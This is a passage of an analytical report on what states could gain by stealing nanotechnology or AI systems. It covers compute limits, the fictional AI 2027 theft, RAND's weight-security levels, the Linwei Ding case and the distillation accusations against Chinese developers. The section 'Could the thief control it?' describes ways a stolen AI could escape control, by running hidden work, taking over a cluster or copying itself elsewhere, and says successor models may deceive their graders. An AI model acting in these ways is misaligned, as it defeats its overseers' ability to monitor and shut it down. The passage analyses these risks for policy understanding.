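He gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how this would keep leads short. Suppose the cost of building a nanofactory halves every year and would be $10 billion in 2060. A state that built one in 2056 would spend $160 billion, while a much poorer country that waited until 2062 would spend $2.5 billion. The first state would have spent 64 times as much for a six-year lead.

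Theft would be very tempting under these conditions. A country that copied the machine in 2056 would have it six years before it could otherwise afford one, without paying the $160 billion. A state that overspent more to get ahead would also have more to lose from theft.

Gubrud's second reason was that several countries would progress at the same time. In 1997, academic and industrial researchers around the world were working towards nanotechnology, and he expected no race until a nanofactory seemed about five years away. He expected the United States, Japan and Europe to lead that race, with Russia, China, India, Israel and others joining in. If he was right, most of the necessary knowledge would be public by the time governments became secretive. A thief would be after the last few years of work, and a state that failed to steal that work could probably do it itself a little later.

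His third reason, nuclear deterrence, applies only to states with nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, which leaves much of the world exposed.

He thought a leader that nevertheless succeeded would have at most a few years to choose between imposing a world order that prevented any competitor and facing a competitor with the same technology. If the leader discovered a theft, it might have to choose immediately. He also thought that fear of someone else's lead would start an arms race even if the lead was implausible. If so, a rumour of theft might be enough to start one.

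### More alarmed writers

Vandermolen expected a state with molecular manufacturing to produce many excellent weapons and to overwhelm any enemy without the technology "promptly and easily". The build-up might take weeks or months. He also thought a secret programme would be hard to detect because, unlike a nuclear programme, it would not need exotic materials that inspectors could recognise from a distance. A state could therefore steal the technology and multiply it before anyone realised.

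The plan from Treder and Phoenix's centre depends even more heavily on one project getting well ahead of the others. It calls for a closely guarded crash programme that would build a nanofactory before any rival and then control how everyone else uses it. If Gubrud was right about parallel progress, the programme would probably not finish far enough ahead to impose its rules. The theft of a single unlocked machine could wreck the arrangement if the centre was right.

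Vandermolen supported the general idea of controlled nanofactories but doubted that one country could manage it alone. He noted that Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India were all researching nanotechnology, and that a purely American programme could fall behind projects that used the whole world's scientists. He preferred an international programme, although he admitted that keeping it secure would be "horrendously difficult". His proposal would give more countries a reason to cooperate, but it would also make it easier for spies from any of them to gain access.

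Vandermolen, the most alarmed military writer here, shares much of Gubrud's doubt about long leads. They differ more over what happens to states without the technology. Vandermolen predicts easy victory over them. Gubrud did not think they would be safe either, but he expected those that could not develop the technology to depend on countries that had it and to make political concessions for access. A state that stole the technology could profit from this dependence without fighting. It could supply nanofactories to governments that the original owner had refused, as Khan's network did with centrifuges, and ask for bases, votes or mineral rights in return.

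### What military nanotechnology is today

Actual military nanotechnology is much more modest than the claims made for it. In the mid-1990s, enthusiasts were already saying that its military uses could upset the balance of power more than nuclear weapons had. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, wrote that the proposed new class of weapons that would change world politics "remains to be realized". Her study focused mainly on Russia, but she also attended scientific conferences to see what researchers were making. At one in 2013, the work with military uses included coated silica particles that stop heavy bleeding, gold nanorods for storing data, and shoe-sole materials that generate electricity as the wearer walks.

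None of this is molecular manufacturing. Drexler has since renamed his idea "atomically precise manufacturing," partly to avoid the confusion. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2015) describes it as using arrays of nanoscale devices to guide reactive molecules, and distinguishes it from the materials science and small devices that people now usually call nanotechnology.

Stealing ordinary nanotechnology brings a state modest gains. Companies already make nanomaterials by the ton for sunscreen, paint, clothing and electronics. A state that stole the recipe for a better coating could make its aircraft slightly more resistant to corrosion, but it would first have to build a plant to produce the coating, and the recipe would not help with that. Industrial espionage of this kind narrowed East Germany's productivity gap by a few points. Advanced computer chips are probably the most valuable ordinary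 nanotechnology, and a state that stole their designs would still need the factories to make them.

Even these gains are not automatic. Kosal found that Russia posed little threat in this field because financial mismanagement and shifting policy kept it from turning research into usable technology. She adds that Soviet military leaders had foreseen the revolution in military affairs that the Americans displayed in 1991, but could not carry it out themselves. She argues that because news of discoveries now spreads so fast, seeing what a technology can do and pursuing it with a clear purpose matter far more than having access to it.

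This argument is strongest for the nanotechnology she studied. A working nanofactory would do much of the manufacturing that Russian institutes failed at, so a badly organised state that stole one could make more use of it. The state would still need engineers who could finish a design and officers willing to change how they fight.

### Could anyone build a nanofactory?

The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules. Smalley had two objections to machines that build things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves many atoms close together, and the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit because they would also be made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one of them might not come off.

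Drexler replied, in an exchange that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position. He cited enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) as evidence that molecular machines can do precise chemistry. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so machines that depended on them could make only the sort of thing living cells make, which excludes steel and silicon chips. He said machines that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry nobody had. Drexler replied that his designs used neither enzymes nor water, and relied on mechanical positioning to make the reactions happen.

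Drexler, who was not a neutral judge of his own debate with Smalley, later claimed that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press and that young researchers felt freer to discuss the subject afterward. Vandermolen, who took the threat seriously, found Smalley's arguments inconclusive and thought the two men often seemed not to address each other's points.

Smalley did not show that Drexler's machines were impossible, but in his last point he identified what is missing, which is a set of reliable reactions that a machine could use one after another to build something strong. Vandermolen's main argument for feasibility is that nature already does a form of molecular manufacturing, because trees turn dirt, water and sunlight into timber. This proves that molecular machines can make large, useful objects from cheap materials. It does not fill the gap Smalley identified, because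 trees work in water, take decades to grow, and make only wood.

In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, examined the question in a review ordered by Congress. According to Drexler, its committee found that the accuracy, speed and efficiency such systems might achieve "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It recommended funding experiments to link the abstract models to reality. Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgement after twenty years of confusion. It was more favourable to him than Smalley's verdict, but fell well short of an endorsement.

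Experiments have since advanced, but they mostly haven't addressed the central difficulty. Physicists had already used the tip of a microscope to push single atoms around in 1989, when a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Xenon hardly bonds with anything, so this involved almost no chemistry. In 2003 researchers in Japan used a tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back by mechanical force, which is the sort of step a nanofactory would have to perform. They moved one atom at a time, whereas a nanofactory would have to place about 10²² atoms a second, with hardly any mistakes, to make 10 kilograms of carbon parts in twelve hours.

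Chemists have made more progress with molecules that move in liquids. In 2013 a team at the University of Manchester described an artificial molecular machine that travelled along a track, picked up three amino acids and joined them in order. Each link took hours, whereas a ribosome adds many amino acids every second. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the inventors of molecular machines, and half of the 2024 prize went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. Drexler suggested in 2006 that engineers could combine such proteins with folded DNA and work step by step towards harder materials. Researchers are now much better at designing the proteins, but as of October 2026 nobody has publicly shown a machine that mechanically places molecules to copy itself or to make any sizeable product.

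Past predictions are another reason for caution. Vandermolen wrote in 2006 that the technology could be fifty years away or only ten, and the earlier date passed in 2016. Lack of money explains some of the delay. The American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1 billion in 2006, but Drexler says its founders took care to spend nothing on molecular manufacturing. The government would presumably have funded that work if it had believed in the Leading Force.

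For now, an intelligence service has no nanofactory to copy or capture. It could collect methods for moving atoms, folding DNA and designing proteins, but scientists publish most of these in journals, where its rivals can read them too.

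## What could a state do with a stolen AI system?

AI developers, unlike would-be builders of nanofactories, already have something to steal. A state could take a model's weights, the methods and code that produced them, chip designs, or some of the developer's staff. How much it gained would depend on the resources it already had, especially chips.

### What each theft provides

| What the thief takes | What it allows at once | What it does not provide | How fast it ages |
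|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model, retraining it and removing its safeguards | Chips, or a way to make the next version | In months in a research race, much more slowly for a task the model already does well |
| Training methods and code | Getting more from the thief's own chips | A finished model | In months to a few years, as others discover or publish the same methods |
| Chip designs | Checking and improving the thief's own designs | A plant that can make the chips | In several years, as better chips replace them |
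| Staff | Advice on what works and what failed | Chips, or the colleagues who stayed behind | Secrets in months, skills in years |

The weights save a thief the most work because they are a finished product. A report by the research institute RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. But they don't contain instructions for making a better model. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with air power. A country that buys fighter aircraft but cannot design or build them will always need a foreign supplier, and a state that relies on stolen weights has the same problem.

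A stolen model keeps its abilities and becomes outdated only in comparison with newer ones. If it can find flaws in software or plan a chemical plant today, it can still do so in five years, although defenders will have fixed many of the flaws by then. It loses value fastest when the thief uses it to compete with someone who has a newer model.

Training methods are less useful at first, because the thief still has to train a model, which takes months and a lot of chips, but they improve every model it trains afterwards. According to another report by RAND, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means cutting it to roughly a third each year. Suppose a thief has a fifth of the victim's compute and its methods are a year out of date. It gets a third as much from each chip, so it effectively has a fifteenth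 of the victim's compute. Stealing the methods would bring it back to a fifth, and it would need more chips to close the rest of the gap.

In the Situational Awareness essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner treats protecting methods as more urgent than protecting model weights. He thinks that the theft of GPT-4's weights would hardly matter, but that developers are already working out the methods AGI will need.

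Methods are also easier to steal than weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), Dean (2025) compares leaking one kilobyte of a month's most valuable research insights with leaking two terabytes of weights. He puts the difference at about a million times, though his figures give about two billion. He also estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American developer had broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. Hiring one of them is a legal way to get much of what a spy would steal. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that methods leak so easily between companies that no country can keep a large lead in them. If so, a thief gains less from stealing methods than RAND's figures suggest, because it would soon have had many of them anyway.

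Chip designs would help China least, because its main problem is manufacturing. According to the same essay, Huawei could make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but only with advanced wafers from the Taiwanese company TSMC. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was trying to replace those wafers, but with lower yields and worse performance. The most advanced plants use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. China would therefore still need a plant that could make a stolen Nvidia design, as it does for Huawei's own designs.

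People bring tacit knowledge, as Riehl did when he helped the Soviets make uranium metal. But human researchers may become less valuable as AI takes over research. In *AI 2027*, removing all of them from the leading company would still slow its work by half in June 2027, but by September they can barely follow what their AIs are doing. A researcher who defected then might not be able to explain the newest system.

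### How many copies could a thief run?

A made-up example shows how chips limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Each active parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition per token.

1. One token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations.
2. A copy that produces 50 tokens a second takes 10¹³ operations a second.
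3. A state has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it gets 20% of that in practice. This gives it 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
4. Dividing by 10¹³ gives 2 million copies.

A thief with a fifth of the chips could run 400,000.

Limited memory lowers both figures, because each copy needs space on the chip to keep track of the text it is working on. Two million copies on 100,000 chips is 20 copies per chip. If each copy needs 10 gigabytes and a chip has 100 gigabytes to spare after storing its share of the weights, only 10 copies fit. The victim can then run 1 million copies and the thief 200,000.

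The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good chips and use them equally well. A thief without the victim's software might get only 5% of a chip's capacity instead of 20%. Each chip could then run 5 copies instead of 10, halving the thief's total until its engineers improved the software.

Still, 200,000 copies working 168 hours a week would put in as many hours as 840,000 people on a 40-hour week. If the model were as good as a skilled engineer, the thief would have gained a workforce larger than that of the whole Soviet bomb project, and could assign all of it to engineering. The thief would also know that its rival had five times as many copies.

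### American and Chinese compute

The thief's share of one-fifth in this example is close to China's actual position. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, as of May 2025. (GPUs are the chips that run most AI.) The AI Futures Project gave the same split for 2024 and expected it to last through 2027. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they had no great sense of China's total but thought 12% was still reasonable.

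China could make serious use of a stolen model even with a fifth of American compute. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. If China had the equivalent of one million, it could run 10 million copies of the model in the example, even with the memory limit, but only by using those chips for nothing else. It would still have difficulty keeping up with an opponent that had the same model and more chips.

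National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute a single project can use. *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and that of DeepSeek, one of the best Chinese developers, at barely 1%. If China pooled its chips in a single project, that project might have 10% of the world total. The essay expected the leading American company to have 15–20% by 2026 or 2027, so the ratio would be at most two to one. The American government could respond by pooling its country's chips too. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan to give the leading company other companies' data centres, which would raise its share from 20% to 50% and make the ratio five to one again.

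So the ratio depends on political decisions as well as factories. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to bring a country's compute into service after deciding to use it for a national purpose. During a crisis, a state that could do this in a week might get more from a stolen model than a state that had more chips but needed a year.

Developers tend to agree that chips matter most. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to them the most important ingredient for developing AI, though Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and is not neutral. Clancy and Naugle add electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and note that a country with plenty of chips can still lack the power or cooling to use them. The AI Futures Project accepts that China has a big energy advantage but expects the number of chips to be the tighter limit until at least 2028.

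### Hacking with a few hundred chips

Some uses need so little compute that the ratio hardly matters. At 10 copies per chip, a thief could run 1,000 copies of the example model on about 100 chips, or 10,000 copies on about 1,000 chips. Many states could obtain that many chips, including some that could never train such a model themselves.

Hacking is the clearest use for a stolen AI system. A single flaw in widely used software can give an attacker access to thousands of computers, and copies of the AI can search for flaws independently. In *AI 2027*, the model that China steals is a little worse than the best human hackers, but its owner can run thousands of copies at once and find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

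Real AI systems have become better at hacking. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was very good at helping human hackers, but that nobody could be sure how good it was alone. By August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. This is a forecasters' judgement, not a test result, but both companies had early access to the best models and strong reasons to protect themselves. Pruet and colleagues use "spiky AI" to mean systems that are extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A state could steal such a system long before anyone had AGI.

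A stolen hacking model would be most dangerous to states that didn't have it. If state B copied the model from state A, A could run the same model on its own networks and fix the flaws it found, possibly before the theft. A third state, C, might not even know the model existed. B's hackers might therefore gain far more against C than against A. C's best protection might be for A to let it use the model too.

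The thief could also use the stolen model to help steal the next one. This would partly make up for the thief being unable to build a successor, as long as the victim's defences didn't improve just as quickly.

Breaking into a country's computer systems does not give a state control of the country. The attacker has to decide which systems matter, keep its access hidden, perhaps for years, and use it when it will help most. Engineers can usually restart a power station that hackers have shut down. A cyberattack could help an army win a battle that starts the same morning, but a state with no army ready to follow the attack would get little lasting benefit from it.

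### Research and industry

Research needs far more compute because AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas. In *AI 2027*, the leading company uses only 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its AI researcher in June 2027, but 25% to run the experiments they design.

A thief with the stolen weights and a fifth of that company's compute could run as many AI researchers as the company by giving them 30% of its own chips. It could not match the company's experiments, because that would take 125% of its chips.

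Adding researchers speeds up AI progress less and less unless they can also run more experiments. The AI Futures Project estimated that if AIs as productive as the best human in the field multiplied a developer's research talent by 1,000, progress would be only 25 times faster. The project therefore argues that China could not make up for a shortage of chips with more human talent. The same reasoning applies to talent China gains by stealing an AI system.

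Chips also affect how well each copy works. Current models do better on hard problems when they can spend longer reasoning, so the same weights can perform better for a state with more chips. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps" in military planning, which are plans that look attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead. A side that can see eight moves ahead can set traps seven moves deep for an opponent that can see only six.

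A thief with fewer chips couldn't plan as far ahead. Suppose every decision has three options worth considering, and the planner examines them all. Looking one move further ahead then takes three times as much compute, so a thief with a fifth of the compute would see about one and a half fewer moves ahead. This small difference often won't matter, but an opponent that knew about it could design its plans around it. Real war is also much less orderly than this, and bad information could easily shorten either side's planning by more than one and a half moves.

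Using AI throughout an economy would take even more compute. In a country with 700 million workers, 400,000 copies would be one for every 1,750 workers. A thief would have to reserve the stolen model for the most valuable work, such as designing chips or weapons, and use models that need less compute for the rest. It could probably get those without stealing them, since the best published models are only a few months behind.

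### From designs to weapons

A state could use a stolen AI system to plan propaganda campaigns or write code for cyberattacks, and it could use the results straight away. If the system designed a missile, the state would still have to build a prototype, test it, fix it, set up a factory, and train people to use the finished weapon. AI could speed up all of these steps, but some would still be slow. Simulations can replace many tests when engineers understand the physics well, but they cannot show how an enemy's secret radar will react.

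Germany, for example, depended on imported saltpetre for explosives when Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to make ammonia from air in 1909. The chemical company BASF needed four more years to open the first large plant, because the process required pressures that no existing industrial equipment could withstand. Pruet and colleagues cite the process as a technology that changed which resources countries depended on. Germany could use it in the First World War because it already had the world's best chemical industry. A country that had stolen Haber's notes but lacked a chemical company as capable as BASF would still have had to import saltpetre.

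A stolen AI might be more useful to the thief than the original is to its owner if the thief can manufacture more. Suppose two states each want a million drones. The victim's newer AI designs a good drone in three months, but the victim's factories can make only 10,000 a month. The thief's older copy takes nine months, but the thief's factories can make 100,000 a month. The thief has its million drones after 19 months, and the victim after 103. Even if the victim's AI could design the drone in a day, the victim would still need about 100 months.

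China is the obvious candidate to steal such a system. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. Pat Fitch of the Los Alamos laboratory similarly told Pruet and colleagues that the country that goes quiet and puts fusion power on the grid, or develops a $500 electric car, could "own the economy of the world".

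The argument works best for weapons that a state needs in large numbers and that ordinary factories can make. It is weaker for stealth aircraft and other complex weapons, where Chinese industry has taken a long time to catch up. An AI that could solve manufacturing problems might help China catch up faster, which would make it worth more to China than to a country whose engineers had already solved those problems. But the state it was stolen from could also use its AI to design better factories, or buy from allies that had them.

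There is little evidence so far that large-scale AI output produces national power of any kind. Pruet and colleagues calculate that American AI chips could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. Yet they find that AI has not qualitatively changed the foundations of any country's power. Either it isn't capable enough or people haven't learned how to use it. Factory owners also took time to learn how to use electricity, which they first used only to replace the central steam engine. If AI's present owners are making a similar mistake, a better-organised thief could overtake them even with a worse model.

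### The theft in *AI 2027*

The theft in *AI 2027* is a useful test of these limits because the scenario gives numbers for them. The fictional scenario, informed by forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises, follows an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent.

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese government merges its companies' research under DeepCent and starts moving their chips to one huge site. Its spies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. A model stolen now would soon be out of date, but if they wait for a better one, they may no longer be able to get in.

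In the scenario AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed at which the fictional company OpenBrain improves its training methods. Chinese spies copy the file, which is about three terabytes, in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain notices that morning. Russia also tries to steal the model and fails. Russian spies regularly steal training methods, but these aren't much use to Russia because it has no strong AI project.

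By August, DeepCent has retrained Agent-2 and is using it for research. It is two months behind OpenBrain and is progressing at half the pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's compute while OpenBrain has 20%.

DeepCent is further behind in capability at two months than it was at six, because AI has sped up OpenBrain's research. Before the theft, AI was making OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about twice as fast as human researchers alone could, so a six-month lead was equal to about a year of ordinary progress. By the summer of 2027, AI makes progress 10 to 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead is equal to 20 to 50 months. The theft has still kept DeepCent in the race, though the weights alone would have achieved less without a spy who also passed on the design of Agent-3, the next model.

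DeepCent's half speed is an assumption of the scenario, and no one has measured anything like it. China also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), but the AI Futures Project published both scenarios, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, using a somewhat different set of predictions. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for when a developer would rather keep its AI than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

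Several of their corrections bear on the theft:

- They had seen no sign by August 2026 that China had merged its AI projects or was giving priority to obtaining compute. Stolen weights would therefore go to a country whose chips were still spread among competing companies, and DeepCent's half speed would be too optimistic.
- The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, when the scenario had expected a gap of three to nine. A thief therefore has several targets of nearly equal value and can choose the one with the weakest security.
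- OpenBrain's fictional security in mid-2026 could withstand criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Lifland and colleagues doubted that the real companies deserved that rating, though they thought the protection of weights in particular might be better.
- The scenario's six-month gap between American and Chinese models was close to the real one.

Slower AI progress would also help a thief that was short of chips. The AI Futures Project thought China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if American export controls stayed weak, and that it would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came that late. In the project's follow-up scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), which is a recommendation and not a forecast, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not delayed it. China would have more of its own chips if it stole a system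 in 2030 than if it stole one in early 2027.

### Could the thief control it?

A state might steal a powerful AI system and then lose control of it. Dean describes three ways this could happen. The system could secretly run its own work on some of its owner's computers. It could take over a whole cluster, so that people would have to alter the hardware to shut it down. Or it could copy itself to computers somewhere else.

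A thief would be less prepared than the developer to tell whether the AI was working against it. The developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in testing, and it has earlier versions for comparison. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an earlier model, Agent-3, check the work of Agent-4, which helps it discover that Agent-4 is working against it. OpenBrain also has tools that look for signs of deception inside the model, but the evidence is still ambiguous enough that the company's leaders argue about it. A thief with only Agent-4's weights could study the inside of the model just as closely, but it would have to build the tools itself and use weaker models as monitors.

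In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2, the model that China steals, mostly does what people want, but its successors learn to deceive the people who grade them. A state could therefore run a stolen model for months without any problem and then lose control of the system it had built with the model's help, because the original's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the next version would behave.

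A state that is behind has more trouble monitoring a stolen system, because monitoring uses chips and slows research, and the state has fewer chips and less time. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is only two months behind them. DeepCent's leaders would presumably find it even harder to stop using their own system, since they are the ones behind.

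A state that steals an AI system also adds to everyone else's risk, because a system that escaped its control could spread to other countries. Suppose the developer has a 10% chance of losing control and the thief has an independent 20% chance. The probability that at least one of them loses control is then 28%. It would be lower if both were likely to fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the weights they share, but it could not be lower than the thief's own 20%.

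Problems less serious than an AI takeover would also reduce the value of the theft. Halstead suggests that unreliable reasoning and imperfect obedience already limit how much AI speeds up programming, and could become the main limit. A state that could not tell which of its stolen model's confident answers were unfounded would have to check everything the model produced, which would be a lot of work with 200,000 copies running.

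In *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies also worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary in return for protection. The adversary would get an advanced system without stealing it, but would be relying on one that had already escaped an owner with more chips and more experience running it.

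## What have states taken from AI developers so far?

The theft in *AI 2027* is fiction. The American government does accuse Chinese companies of copying from American AI developers on a huge scale, but nearly all the copying it describes is distillation, which does not involve taking the weights. The evidence differs greatly between weights, trade secrets and distillation. Washington has not publicly proved that the Chinese government ordered any of these three kinds of copying.

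### Weights

No theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. American officials made detailed accusations against Chinese developers in 2026, but mainly of distillation. An intelligence agency that knew of a theft of weights might keep quiet, though, to avoid revealing how it knew.

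Model weights have leaked without any state stealing them. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's model LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked an early version of a Mistral model. Both leaks made the files available to everyone, so no state gained an advantage over the others.

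The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen weights. Fuchs had stolen the American implosion design by 1948, but the theft was not confirmed until he confessed in 1950. AI companies can also be slow to disclose intrusions. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though not the models themselves. The public learned of this from The New York Times more than a year later. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

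RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five levels of security by the strongest attack each should stop:

1. Attempts by amateurs.
2. Opportunistic attacks by professional criminals or hackers.
3. Attacks by organised crime groups, and theft by insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable states.
5. Operations to which those states give top priority.

A state that believed a model would determine who dominates the world would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so the developer would need security level 5. The common estimate in 2025 was that developers were at level 2 or 3. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, cites RAND's finding that even large investments in security might not stop the states with the most resources.

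The companies' statements are consistent with this. When Anthropic strengthened its protection of weights in May 2025, it said it did not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended level 4 for an AI that could fully automate AI research, probably the system a rival would most want. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have made security commitments, but that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

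A determined state could therefore probably have stolen a leading model's weights by now. One may have done so secretly, tried and failed, or decided to wait for a better model, as China does in *AI 2027*.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a network card that carries data within the supercomputer. The department's list of trade secrets includes no model weights.

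While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) quotes a company document: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The plan was optimistic because chip designs are of little use without a plant to make the chips.

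In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of such proof and upheld the trade-secret convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

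Prosecutors had some evidence that Ding wanted to help China. He applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help the country reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, at least several months after he copied the files, and the judge's ruling concerned what he knew or intended when he copied them.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the partial acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements have "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to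 the Associated Press in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

It is unclear what China gained from the theft. The Justice Department's account of the evidence describes Ding's promises to investors, but no working supercomputer. Ding clearly stole valuable secrets for a Chinese business, but his case is poor evidence of a state campaign.

### The distillation campaigns

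A developer can distil a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, and can also use the stronger model to write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's work. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese companies allegedly doing it with American models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, using software tools and reasoning through multi-step tasks. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its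 access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs.

The White House took up the accusation in a memorandum on 23 April, in which the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six companies and the models each had allegedly copied.

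| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Claim about the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Did not claim that it directed the campaigns |
| 23 April | White House | Foreign entities "principally based in China" | Accused the entities, not the government |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI, CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Likely aware of the campaigns |

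The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is cautious, as The Next Web points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies' view is that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. Some headlines went further, such as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which accused the country even though the April accusation was against companies.

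Anthropic says it identified each developer with high confidence from technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies had seen the same activity in some cases, but it has not published the records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips, which it says the campaigns make more necessary. Still, OpenAI and three government agencies have made similar accusations, so it seems likely that at least some of the companies ran such campaigns on a large scale.

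### China's reply

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller reply in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. The ministry rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, an embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

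Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's progress, especially its open models. They may be right about the motive, but the problem could be real even if the US government is exaggerating it for political reasons.

The American agencies agree with Beijing that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but complain that these companies got around restrictions on access. Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude in China. CyberScoop notes that American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained models on their work without permission. The lawsuits weaken Washington's moral case, but they are not evidence that the campaigns did not happen.

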